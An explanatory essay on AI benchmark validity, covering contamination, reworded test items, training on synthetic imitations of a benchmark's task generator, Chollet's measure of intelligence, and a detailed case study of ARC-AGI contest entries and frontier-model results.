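# Benchmark validity when training targets the process that generates the test tasks

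## What a benchmark score is meant to show, and how training can break the link

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers run different systems on the same tasks and take a higher score as a sign of greater ability in an area such as mathematics, programming, or reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Developers can weaken that inference without seeing the test. If they work out how a benchmark's makers produce its tasks, they can produce thousands of similar ones with worked solutions and train a model on them. The model's score will probably rise, but researchers cannot tell from the score alone whether the underlying ability rose just as much, a little, or not at all.

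### From a score to an ability

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. Its example is GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric counts the answers that match exactly.

Nobody can measure multi-step reasoning or personality directly. Psychologists call such a quantity a construct, and they call the degree to which a score reflects it construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the core of the idea to Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 work. Tests of the same construct should agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other things (discriminant validity). This gives a rough check on surprising results.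 If a model's score rises sharply on one mathematics benchmark but stays the same on several others, the rise probably reflects something specific to that benchmark rather than an improvement in mathematics.

As Bean and colleagues point out, the tasks in a benchmark are effectively a sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. The sample comes from a generating process, or generator, which may be a program, a recipe for collecting data, or people following design rules. Ordinary statistics can support inferences from the sampled tasks to everything the generator might have produced, although only 16% of the 445 benchmarks in their review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Inferring the ability the benchmark is meant to measure from performance on the generator's output is a different kind of step, and a bigger sample does not make it more reliable. For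 example, the AIME, a mathematics competition that students sit without calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles large numbers, however many AIME questions one used. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) goes further, concluding that no dataset can stand for a "general" ability such as understanding language, because every dataset is finite, specific and the product of somebody's choices.

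The held-out test set is machine-learning researchers' standard safeguard against one kind of misleading score. They split a set of examples at random, train a model on one part and score it on the other. The two parts are identically distributed, meaning that they come from the same generating process and differ only by chance. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that every correlation that held in training therefore reappears in the test with the same characteristics, so the test score is a reasonable estimate of performance on further examples of the same sort. This method has also worked well in practice. After thousands of papers had reused one public image-recognition test over several years, models still ranked much the same on new pictures.

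Organisers keep a private test set hidden from developers, but scores on it still give no evidence about how a system handles examples of a different kind from those it was trained on. Sculley and colleagues at the competition platform Kaggle argue that generative AI needs to be tested on tasks unlike anything the system has met. To allow this, they drop the requirement that test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples.

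### Leaks, rewordings, imitations and broad learning

The simplest way for training to inflate a score is for test tasks to leak into the training data, often from public web pages, so that the model learns the answers. This is usually called contamination, and developers look for it by searching for text that appears in both the test and the training data. OpenAI counted a shared run of 13 words as contamination for GPT-3 and a shared run of 50 characters for GPT-4, according to *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023).

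Rewording a task defeats such a search. Yang and colleagues had a strong language model paraphrase each task in three well-known tests, and try again whenever an overlap check still flagged the result. For example, "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" became "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". They then trained small open models on the paraphrased tests. Llama 2 13B, a model from Meta, rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K, and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects. CodeLlama 13B rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks on which GPT-4 scored 67.0%. A check for shared ten-word runs found none of the reworded MMLU questions. That check would fail whatever model was trained on the questions, but the size of the gains is no guide to ordinary training, because the models are old and small and the MMLU runs went over the reworded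 test sixteen times.

A reworded task has the same answer as the original, which is why it counts as contamination. Yang and colleagues also found a case in GSM8K that is harder to classify. One test problem says that Emil is 19 and that when he turns 24, he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. It asks for the sum of the father's and brother's current ages. In a problem from the public training set, Diane is 16, and when she turns 30, she will be half as old as Alex and twice as old as Allison. The answers are 50 and 47. A model that has memorised Diane's answer will get Emil's problem wrong, but one that has memorised the steps will get it right, though it may not be able to solve many other kinds of age problem. They left open whether this is contamination.

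Generator-targeted training is the Diane case on a large scale. Developers study a benchmark's public examples or design rules, write a program or prompt a model to make new, "synthetic" tasks of the same kind, attach solutions, and train on the result. They can do this without seeing any test items or including them in the training data. The practice is not rare or especially secret. *Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes imitating a target benchmark's training or validation set as a "mainstream method" in mathematical reasoning. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (Davidson, Seguin and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers who invent ways of making synthetic data most often evaluate them by simulating an existing benchmark and scoring the trained model on its held-out set. It warns that the data may end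 up fitting the benchmark's quirks. On Kaggle, teams have reverse-engineered the process behind synthetic competition data, which Sculley and colleagues list as a form of leakage. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, has made a related charge about frontier models.

Training can also improve a benchmark score without targeting the benchmark. A model trained on many textbooks and programs may get better at word problems even if nobody was trying to raise its GSM8K score. The sign of this kind of learning is transfer, meaning improvement on tasks unlike those in the training data. The distinction from generator-targeted training is not sharp, because enough imitation tasks may also teach a general skill, and a developer's intentions can't be inferred from a score. However, researchers can measure how far a gain transfers to other tasks.

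Searches for shared text compare strings of characters, so they can reliably find only leaks. A reworded task keeps the content of the test item but changes the strings. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) ran several developers' published cleaning procedures over training examples that share the underlying logic of a test item in different words. No single procedure removed more than 6.5% of them. Better detection would not solve the problem with synthetic tasks, because even a perfect search for test items would correctly report the data clean.

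The same researchers ran a small trial of what amounts to generator-targeted training. They split each benchmark in half, trained the open model Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of one half, with worked solutions from a stronger model, and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form, accuracy on the half left out of training rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, level with the other half. Accuracy on a separate test of detective puzzles stayed at about 28%, but this is weak evidence against transfer because the model was close to guessing on those puzzles before and after training. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, the score on the left-out half rose 7 points and the score on HumanEval, a separate coding benchmark, rose almost 12, so the learning carried over. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, training on the rewritten versions barely helped, and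 in one variant it lowered performance. Scores on the left-out halves of MuSR and MBPP both rose, and only the separate tests gave any reason to interpret the two gains differently.

### Skill, and the efficiency of acquiring it

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from Chollet (2019). *On the Measure of Intelligence* distinguishes skill, which is how well a system does at a task, from the efficiency with which it acquires new skills, and defines intelligence as that efficiency. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person's skill at it is good evidence of a general capacity to learn. A chess program's skill may instead come from its programmers' knowledge or a large amount of data, in which case it isn't good evidence of that capacity.

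Chollet claims that unlimited priors (knowledge that developers build in) or unlimited training data can produce any level of skill. His example is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar one in its memory and repeats the action stored there. The table has almost no ability to generalize, but it can master any video game for which someone can generate unlimited data, because a dense enough memory always holds a near match.

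The paper gives the idea a formal version. Schematically, each task contributes

expected value of (skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience),

and a system's intelligence is the average of these contributions over a chosen range of tasks, with a weight for how much one values each. The last three quantities are lengths of computer programs. Take the shortest program that solves the task well enough. Priors are the share of its length that one saves by having the untrained system to hand. Experience adds up the further shares that become available as training data arrive. Generalization difficulty is the share that someone would still have to write, given the untrained system and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly. Nobody can compute these lengths exactly, and the formula is mostly useful for the direction in which it points. Suppose a developer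 trains a model on 100,000 imitation tasks before the test begins. Much of the solution is now inside the system that arrives at the test. Priors go up, generalization difficulty drops towards zero, and the same test score counts for far less.

This is also why Chollet includes the developer in the definition of generalization. A system can handle situations that are new to it but that its developers prepared it for. "Developer-aware" generalization requires situations that are new to both. New levels of a video game do not qualify when the program that generates them is public, because developers can generate as many practice levels as they like. For this reason, Chollet regarded any fixed "master" program behind a test as a weakness, and he made most tasks by hand for his own benchmark, the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC, now ARC-AGI. Making tasks by hand slows imitation, but people who follow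 design rules are still a generating process, and others can study the tasks they produce.

Chollet's definition will seem perverse to anyone who mainly wants work done, because it gives a low score to a system that arrives already able to do a task. A firm has little reason to care how many synthetic ledgers a model needed to learn bookkeeping. If developers can generate practice material for every common task, skill may be all anyone needs. Spiesberger and colleagues call a version of this argument a fundamental objection to their own project. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a different objection, that a definition so close to one class of abstract puzzle risks measuring aptitude at those puzzles.

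Chollet claims no "one true" definition of intelligence, accepts task performance as the right measure where the task is the end goal, and lists ARC's validity as not yet established. But filling in ARC's coloured grids has no use in itself, so a score is valuable only for what it predicts about other tasks, and that prediction depends on how the skill was acquired. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of grade-school word problems. The argument would not apply to a benchmark of real bookkeeping as long as bookkeeping stayed the same. The objection therefore counts against treating learning efficiency as the whole meaning of "intelligence". *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the paper, reaches a similar conclusion, doubting the reduction while granting that efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. Still, when a score serves as evidence about tasks outside the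 test, readers need to know how much of the test the training had already covered. Spiesberger and colleagues make a similar request in their reply, that developers who aim to cover everything should say so.

### A model of coverage

A small model shows how much can turn on this. Its numbers are invented. Suppose that every task a generator produces belongs to some type, such as "reflect the shape in the line" or "ages now and ages later". Let c be coverage, the share of the test's task types that the training data already contain. Let r be the model's success rate on covered types and g its success rate on new ones. The expected score is then

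S = c·r + (1 − c)·g.

A model with r = 0.95 and g = 0.10 is very good at the task types it has practised and poor at all others. With no imitation tasks in training, c = 0 and S = 10%. With c = 0.8, S = 0.76 + 0.02 = 78%, although the model is no better than before at types it has not practised.

High coverage does not take much data. If there are K equally likely types and a developer generates N synthetic tasks at random, the chance of missing any given type is (1 − 1/K)^N, so expected coverage is 1 − (1 − 1/K)^N. For K = 1,000, some 1,609 tasks give coverage of about 0.8, and about 2,300 give 0.9. Planning can raise coverage further. Davidson and colleagues describe a system that maps the possible types in a tree and then samples from it. In their worked example, 100 tasks spread over 200 combinations of features give coverage of 0.5, where random draws would give about 0.39. Real types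 are not equally common, which helps the developer at first because the frequent ones turn up early, but the last few take many more tasks to find.

Suppose the organisers keep a private set of 120 tasks, identically distributed with the public ones, and nothing leaks. The model with c = 0.8 scores about 78%. The standard error is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 120), or about 4 points, so the result will usually land between 71% and 85%. This accurately estimates how the model does on this generator's output, but it does not measure g, because another model with no coverage and g = 0.78 would get the same score. Even knowing c and r exactly would help little, because doubling g from 0.10 to 0.20 raises the score by only 2 points, half a standard error. Keeping the tasks secret does not prevent coverage, because the public examples have already shown developers what the tasks are like. Similarly, a new test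 that copies an old benchmark's design, as some mathematics tests do, can expose leaked answers but does not change coverage.

Organisers can tell the two models apart with a shifted test set, whose tasks they deliberately draw from a different process than the public examples. If the practised model's training covers only a tenth of the new types, its score is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 18.5%, while the model with g = 0.78 still scores 78%.

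The formula leaves out partial transfer between types. Practice on reflections may help with rotations, so success on a new type can lie anywhere between g and r, depending on how similar it is to the types the model has practised. The drop from a private score to a shifted one therefore depends on how far the tasks are shifted as well as on the model's ability, and a large enough shift can make almost any system look bad.

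The formula also holds g fixed, but training may raise it. Training on 1,609 varied puzzles could make a model better at puzzles in general, much as the MBPP training helped on HumanEval. Suppose g rose from 0.10 to 0.40. The shifted score would rise from 18.5% to 45.5%. The private score would rise only from 78% to 84%, a difference that could easily go undetected with 120 tasks.

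## ARC-AGI puzzles in open competition: documented synthetic training sets

ARC-AGI is an unusually well-documented case because teams must publish their code and methods to win prizes in its yearly contest, which the ARC Prize Foundation runs on Kaggle. The 2025 winners trained on 103,000 synthetic puzzles and scored 24% on the private test set of ARC-AGI-2. In 2026, four teams scored over 85%. Most of that rise probably came from stronger open models and better ways of running them rather than from more synthetic puzzles, though there is little evidence about the winning entry.

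### The puzzles and the test sets

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe the ARC-AGI format in *ARC Prize 2025*. Each task has two or more demonstration pairs, most often three, each with an input grid and an output grid. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, and every cell has one of ten colours. The solver then gets a new input and has two attempts to produce the whole output grid exactly. In a simple invented example, every input contains several coloured shapes and every output keeps only the largest. The solver has to work out this rule from the pairs and apply it to new shapes.

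The tasks require no language or facts about the world. They rely on what psychologists call Core Knowledge, such as the idea of an object or simple counting, which children typically have before age four. People wrote all the tasks, and each follows its own rule. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the format of ARC-AGI-1 but has more complex tasks. Between two and ten members of the public tried each one, and the organisers kept only tasks that at least two of them solved.

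ARC-AGI-1 has 400 public training tasks and 400 public evaluation tasks. For ARC-AGI-2, *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) reports 1,000 public training tasks, 767 of them carried over from ARC-AGI-1, and 120 public evaluation tasks. Chollet and colleagues give only 400 training tasks. Another 240 tasks are hidden from competitors. Half of these are semi-private. The organisers have never published them but have sent them to commercial models over the internet, so they may have leaked. These 120 tasks determine the scores on Kaggle's "public leaderboard" during a contest. The other 120 are fully private and decide the final ranking. Entries run offline on four modest graphics processors for at most twelve hours.

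The organisers calibrated the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation sets to be statistically alike, so that a score on one predicts the score on another. This seems to have worked, because when Nguyen and Trinh tested one of their systems on the public evaluation tasks under contest conditions, the result matched its score on the semi-private set. But the calibration also means that developers can study 120 public tasks similar to those that will decide the contest.

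Coverage, as discussed in the previous section, should be close to zero if a "type" of task is a whole rule, because each task has its own rule. But the concepts that make up the rules recur across tasks. Chollet and colleagues explain that the public training tasks are meant to expose test-takers to all the Core Knowledge the test requires. Vakde goes slightly further in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, claiming that every concept needed in the evaluation set is already in the training set. A developer who generates enough combinations of these concepts can therefore prepare a model for rules they have never seen.

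### Three ways of imitating the puzzle-makers

The most literal approach is Michael Hodel's RE-ARC. Hodel worked out the rule behind each of the 400 public training tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and wrote a program for each task to generate new examples. For the invented task above, such a program would scatter random shapes over a grid, then delete all but the largest. A separate verifier for each task checks the examples. The programs can produce unlimited examples, but, as Nguyen and Trinh point out, these are only new instances of 400 known rules. A model trained on RE-ARC gets more practice at those rules and their ingredients, but no new combinations.

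In 2024 Li and colleagues automated the invention of rules in a project known as BARC. People wrote seed programs, each of which generates one kind of puzzle, and a language model remixed them into new programs. Running these programs produced hundreds of thousands of puzzles with answers. Li and colleagues used the puzzles to train one kind of model to write a program that turns inputs into outputs, and another to produce the answer grid directly.

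NVARC, the team that won in 2025, relied even more on a language model, which wrote both the puzzles and the code behind them. In *NVARC solution to ARC-AGI-2 2025*, Sorokin and Puget describe a multi-stage pipeline that produced 103,000 synthetic puzzles. They also released 3.2 million augmented puzzles. Augmentation usually means rotating, reflecting or recolouring the grids, which gives a model more examples without adding new rules. They used these puzzles, RE-ARC and two smaller puzzle collections to train Qwen3 4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

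NVARC's model also trains during the test, a technique called test-time training. For each task, the released version trains briefly on 128 rotated and recoloured copies of the demonstrations. It then searches for likely answer grids and submits the two to which it assigns the highest probability across other rotations and colourings of the task. The contest entry combined this model with a second, much smaller network.

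In both BARC and NVARC, the main check on the puzzles was that the code ran. Running a program guarantees that the answer follows that program's rule, but the demonstrations may fit several rules, which would make the "correct" answer partly arbitrary. Two programs that look different may also do the same thing. Nguyen and Trinh found no report of a check for either problem in the descriptions of the two projects.

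Results from their own generator suggest that both problems are common. It assembles rules from a fixed vocabulary of operations, such as selecting an object or filling a hole. No two of its 89,600 candidate programs had the same code, but about 35,000 behaved the same as another, allowing for rotations and reflections. For 29% of the rules they then tried, the generator found no puzzle that both excluded the closest competing rules and could not be solved by a set of simple shortcuts. Programs written by a language model may have these problems more or less often, but a figure such as 103,000 puzzles probably overstates the number of different things a model can learn from them.

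### How much the synthetic puzzles added

NVARC scored 24.03% on the private set in 2025, ahead of the ARChitects, the previous year's winners, at 16.53% and MindsAI at 12.64%. These scores don't show how much of the lead came from the synthetic puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) describes the entry as "synthetic-data-driven", but NVARC also improved the ARChitects' 2024 method and added the second network, while the ARChitects had switched to a different kind of model.

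Nguyen and Trinh provide some evidence of how much the model's prior training contributes on its own. They ran NVARC's released model without test-time training or its usual search, and let a larger model choose between its guesses. It scored 10.42% on the semi-private tasks, against an average of 28.96% for the full system. Prior training therefore produced roughly a third of the score, and the rest depended on what the system did after it saw each task. Prior training may well have made that later learning easier, so the one-third figure does not measure how much the synthetic puzzles contributed.

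They also trained the released model further on various sets of puzzles. One version trained on 1,920 real tasks, all the public ones from both versions of ARC-AGI, with many appearing twice. It averaged 31.72% over 22 runs, almost 3 points better than the original. Adding synthetic puzzles did not help. A version trained on the same real tasks plus 95,993 puzzles from Nguyen and Trinh's generator scored 28.61%. Six standalone runs of models trained with extra synthetic puzzles scored between 26.53% and 29.31%, about the same as the original model. Identical systems vary by about 2 points from run to run, so a single result means little, but chance is unlikely to explain why all six fell short of the real-task average.

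One of these models trained mainly on 36,000 puzzles produced by 72 short programs. Its accuracy on new puzzles from those programs rose from 5.8% to 61.7%. On real ARC-AGI-2 tasks, which the programs did not generate, it went from 9 correct answers out of 47 to 8.

Their larger corpus also differs measurably from ARC-AGI-2. The output grid has the same shape as the input in 10% of its pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set. Every input contains exactly six colours, and no output is larger than its input. The rules apply their operations in a fixed order, whereas ARC-AGI-2's designers wanted some rules to interact or to depend on a cue in the grid. These differences make it less surprising that fewer than 2,000 real tasks were more useful than 96,000 artificial ones.

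Nguyen and Trinh started with a model already trained on NVARC's 103,000 puzzles, so their experiments measure only the value of adding more puzzles, which may also have resembled ARC less than NVARC's did. The results therefore don't prove that the original puzzles were useless. Measuring their contribution would require training the same 4-billion-parameter model without them and entering it under the same conditions.

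### Systems with little exposure

The table compares NVARC with four systems that trained on few puzzles or none. The scores come from different test sets, so small differences between them are not meaningful.

| System | What it learned from | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | Only the puzzle it is solving | 20–34% | 4% | Chollet and colleagues |
| Tiny Recursive Model | ARC puzzles, starting from scratch | 45% | 8% | Chollet and colleagues |
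| Vakde's small transformer | Public training and evaluation puzzles, with the test answers hidden | 44% | 7% | Vakde |
| AlexNot | Built-in pattern-matchers, with no neural network | not given | 13.33% | Case and Danger |
| NVARC | Ordinary language-model training, then 103,000 synthetic puzzles and other puzzle sets | not given | 24.03% | Chollet and colleagues |

CompressARC has the least exposure. For each puzzle, it trains a new network of 76,000 randomly set parameters on that puzzle alone, looking for the shortest description that accounts for the demonstrations, and then gives its answer. This takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on an ordinary graphics card. CompressARC uses no practice puzzles, so its 20% on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set cannot come from coverage in the training data. The score can still come from priors, in Chollet's sense of knowledge that developers build in, because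 people who knew what ARC puzzles look like designed the network and its training method.

The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters and improves its answer over up to 16 rounds. Vakde's model is a very small but otherwise ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and trains in an hour and a half. Both began with random weights and learned from ARC puzzles. Vakde's training set included the demonstrations from the evaluation puzzles, but not the answers to their test inputs. The contest permits this, since every entrant receives the demonstrations, and NVARC does something similar one task at a time.

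AlexNot shows how hard it is to define "no exposure". Case and Danger built it without a neural network (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*). It searches for a short program that reproduces the demonstrations, guided by pattern-matchers for basic concepts. Each task takes 30 seconds of CPU time and costs far less than a cent. The pattern-matchers are again priors, and people who write such heuristics can look at the public tasks as they work. The 13.33% is a score on public tasks, so it may slightly overstate the system's ability.

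Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC and scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, which they take as a sign that symbolic and neural methods work better together. The released NVARC model averages about 29% on the same tasks, and a rerun can easily change a score by 2 points, so the combination may be better, but one result is not enough to establish that.

Training on large numbers of synthetic puzzles does not seem to have been essential on ARC-AGI-1. Small models trained without any reached 44% or 45% on public tasks, while the ARChitects' system, which started from a pretrained language model, won the 2024 contest with 53.5% on the private set. The gap is wider on ARC-AGI-2, where the small models scored 7% or 8% and NVARC scored 24%. Synthetic puzzles account for at most part of this difference, since NVARC's main model is more than 500 times the size of the Tiny Recursive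 Model and was pretrained on a large amount of ordinary text.

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. This is higher than any of Nguyen and Trinh's runs with NVARC's model, so a model needs neither large size nor pretraining on text to score at that level. However, Faisal does not describe the model's training data. Training from scratch rules out pretraining on the web, but not training on a very large set of synthetic puzzles. The result would be strong evidence for the value of such puzzles if the model used such a set, and evidence against their importance if it did not.

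### The 2026 contest

The 2026 contest set a target of 85% on the private evaluation set, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. The foundation released the results on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. Faisal reports that four teams in all reached the target and shared a $150,000 bonus. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same winning score and adds that Chen received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

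Neither report explains how Chen trained the system. Faisal mentions symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation as general themes of the year, but those themes would fit almost any serious entry. It is therefore unclear whether synthetic puzzles contributed to the 91.25%. The best evidence about what changed between 2025 and 2026 comes from two other entries whose developers described their methods.

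Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reports 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which is based on the semi-private tasks. The system runs an open model called Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as a team of coding agents. Each agent separately writes, runs and corrects a program meant to turn the inputs into the outputs. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Much of the remaining work went into compressing the model to fit the contest's hardware. At least one submission also used weights from further reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens the model's attempts that earn a reward. In the abstract, Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices in design, inference and training, and does not list synthetic puzzles among them. Frieder also does not identify there the tasks used for reinforcement learning, which could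 have been ARC-like puzzles.

Nguyen and Trinh worked with three open models and reported more of their intermediate results. Their best set-up for NVARC's model averaged 33.06%. They then tried Qwen3.8-27B, a general reasoning model that writes tens of thousands of words of working before it answers. The ARC Prize Foundation had measured this model at about 42% on the semi-private tasks with no time limit. Under contest limits it first scored 26.81%, which Nguyen and Trinh raised to 44.03%. They attribute most of the gain to how they ran the model, such as starting a long first attempt at every puzzle before making any second attempts. They trained it further on only 1,036 of its own reasoning traces, all from public tasks it had answered correctly. Their best result, 56.67%, came from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with a tool for checking programs.

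Synthetic puzzles contributed very little to this progress. Nguyen and Trinh added them to the reasoning model's training in later experiments, but none of the resulting models did better on real tasks. In an earlier attempt, they had trained the model to give answers without reasoning, using 36,000 synthetic puzzles and about 1,200 real ones. It scored 2.08%, only slightly above the original model's score of about 1.5% without reasoning.

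Frieder started from the same open model as Nguyen and Trinh, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and ran it on the same kind of hardware against the same semi-private tasks, but their scores differ by about 30 points. What the base model had already learned cannot explain that difference. Either Frieder's agents make much better use of the model, or the extra training helped, or both.

ARC puzzles suit coding agents because the demonstrations work as a partial verifier. An agent can run its program on them and discard it if any output is wrong. A program may reproduce every demonstration and still fail on the test input, but the check removes most bad ideas with little computation. A system that can propose, test and revise rules depends less on having practised similar ones. On this reading, part of the rise in scores since 2025 is a real gain in solving unfamiliar puzzles. However, Chollet and colleagues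 argue that current reasoning systems can reliably automate tasks only where there is a signal to check answers against and the model already has enough knowledge of the domain.

### Exposure inside the base model

That condition matters because teams that start from a strong open model inherit the effects of its training data. The contest's rules make it likely that this data includes ARC-like material, because winners must open-source their work. Anyone has been able to download NVARC's puzzles since the 2025 contest, and a company collecting public data for its next model could include them deliberately or by accident. In 2025, ARC Prize already believed that something like this was inflating scores on both versions of ARC-AGI, because a model trained on enough public data can "overfit" a private set that is too similar to the public one. ARC Prize could not tell whether developers were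 doing this on purpose or how much it helped.

A team's list of its own training data may be a poor guide to how much practice its system has had, because the base model may already have trained on similar puzzles. NVARC at least disclosed its 103,000 puzzles. Nguyen and Trinh's 1,036 traces look like very light preparation by comparison, but Qwen3.8-27B may have trained on any number of grid puzzles before they started. They found that extra synthetic puzzles did not help, which could mean either that such practice is of little use to a reasoning model or that the model had already had as much as it could benefit from.

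Comparing scores on public and hidden tasks would not show whether a model had practised on imitation puzzles, because the organisers made the sets alike and such practice would raise both scores together. Qwen3.8-27B scored 49.86% on the public evaluation tasks in one of Nguyen and Trinh's tests, and about 42% on the semi-private ones when the foundation tested it. With 120 tasks in each set, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so the gap is weak evidence that the model had seen the public tasks.

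Puzzles from an unrelated source would be a better test. Nguyen and Trinh happened to run a small test of this kind when they gave 30 puzzles from their own generator to versions of Qwen3.8-27B. With a generous limit on thinking, the models solved between 3 and 5 of them, or 10% to 17%. The same models solved 30% to 33% of the public evaluation tasks on single attempts, but some of those tasks had been in their training data. The drop could be because the models had practised on ARC-like puzzles but not on these, or because the new puzzles, which have larger grids, were simply harder. Nguyen and Trinh did not test the new puzzles on people, so there is no human score to show how much of the drop is due to difficulty.

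## ARC-AGI puzzles and frontier models: reading training from outputs

Unlike winners of the ARC Prize contest, who must publish their code and methods, companies that sell AI models do not have to publish their training data. Outsiders can only study the models' scores, answers and visible reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation has concluded from such evidence that frontier models were trained heavily on ARC-like puzzles. The training data almost certainly included ARC material, but it is much less clear whether any company mass-produced imitation puzzles, or how many points such training added to the models' scores.

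### The loop

The foundation sets out its argument in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces its third benchmark. A developer asks a model to write new tasks in the style of the benchmark and then solve them. A verifier rejects the wrong solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning traces that led to the right ones. The improved model then writes and solves more tasks. The foundation thinks this can scale to millions of tasks.

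ARC puzzles suit the loop because a computer can check the answers. For example, if the model writes each puzzle as a short program, running the program produces the correct output grid, and the verifier only has to compare the model's answer with that grid. The developer needs some public puzzles to imitate but no private ones. The loop trains a model on the reasoning between the grids and the answer, whereas NVARC's model for the 2025 contest learned to go straight from one to the other.

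Without such practice, a model has to adapt at test time. It proposes a rule, checks it against the demonstrations, rejects it and tries another. Practice could make the right rule come to mind sooner. Suppose that each try has an independent probability p of producing the right rule, and that the model recognises the rule when it finds it. The chance of success within n tries is then

1 − (1 − p)^n.

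If a model has a 1% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent try, it needs 100 tries to have a 63% chance of solving it at least once. If practice raises the chance per try to 50%, two tries give it a 75% chance. These invented numbers illustrate why the foundation says that dense enough practice could greatly reduce or even remove the need for test-time adaptation. A high score would then mostly reflect what the model learned before the test.

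The argument depends on the private tasks being very similar to the public ones, as they are in ARC-AGI-2. The foundation believes that models have overfitted to both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in this way, "either incidentally or intentionally", but it does not name a company that ran the loop. Chollet and colleagues had already claimed in January 2026 that models overfitted, without mentioning automatically generated tasks, and had acknowledged that they could not measure the effect.

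Nguyen and Trinh failed to improve their models with extra synthetic puzzles. This is some evidence against a large effect, but they used far fewer than the millions the foundation has in mind.

### Green for 3, magenta for 6

Both papers support the charge with the same excerpt from Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model that reasons at length before answering. Language models receive ARC puzzles as arrays of digits, each standing for a colour. While working on one puzzle, Gemini wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC uses these colours for 3 and 6, but the foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour scheme.

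Gemini is unlikely to have guessed the colours, because a model picking two different names at random from ARC's ten would have only a 1 in 90 chance of getting both right. It was also not using the usual terminal colour codes, in which 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan. The foundation reasonably infers that Gemini recognised ARC data from the format alone.

However, Gemini could have learned the colours without training on any synthetic puzzles. The public tasks have been online since 2019, along with code that displays them in colour. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, 913 teams entered the 2020 Kaggle contest, and more than 1,400 entered in each of 2024 and 2025. Many entrants post code and discuss puzzles in public. The foundation published its test prompt in December 2024, together with another model's attempts at the puzzles, so Gemini might have learned to associate even the prompt's wording with ARC.

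A model trained on ordinary web pages or one trained on a million imitation puzzles could have written that sentence, so the excerpt is strong evidence of exposure to ARC but almost no evidence about the loop. It also comes from one model, and the foundation does not report how often the colour names appeared. Knowing that 6 means magenta does little to help directly in solving a puzzle, since the colours are arbitrary. Reasoning that reproduced the quirks of a particular synthetic collection would be more revealing.

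### The o3 episode

In one earlier case, OpenAI did disclose some ARC training for a preview of its o3 model. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports that the preview scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks with six samples per task, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples at an estimated cost of $4,560 per task. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored 5%.

OpenAI told the foundation that it had trained this version on 300 puzzles, 75% of the public training set. The foundation had not tested a version without that training, so it could not tell how much the training had contributed to the score.

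Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the announcement that the company had not done specific work for the benchmark, though he also seemed to say that OpenAI targets it. An OpenAI employee added that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that the final model had received no extra ARC training. Chollet said that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had not generated synthetic ARC puzzles. These statements are consistent because the foundation publishes the training set for people to train on, and a developer can include it in a large mixture of tasks without starting a special project. It is still unclear how OpenAI used the 300 puzzles to train o3. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model might attempt each puzzle many times.

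OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed that it was not the model the foundation had tested. At medium effort, the released version scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 3% on ARC-AGI-2. At high effort, it often failed to return an answer, so the foundation left those runs off its leaderboard. The previous December, the foundation had predicted that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with a lot of computation.

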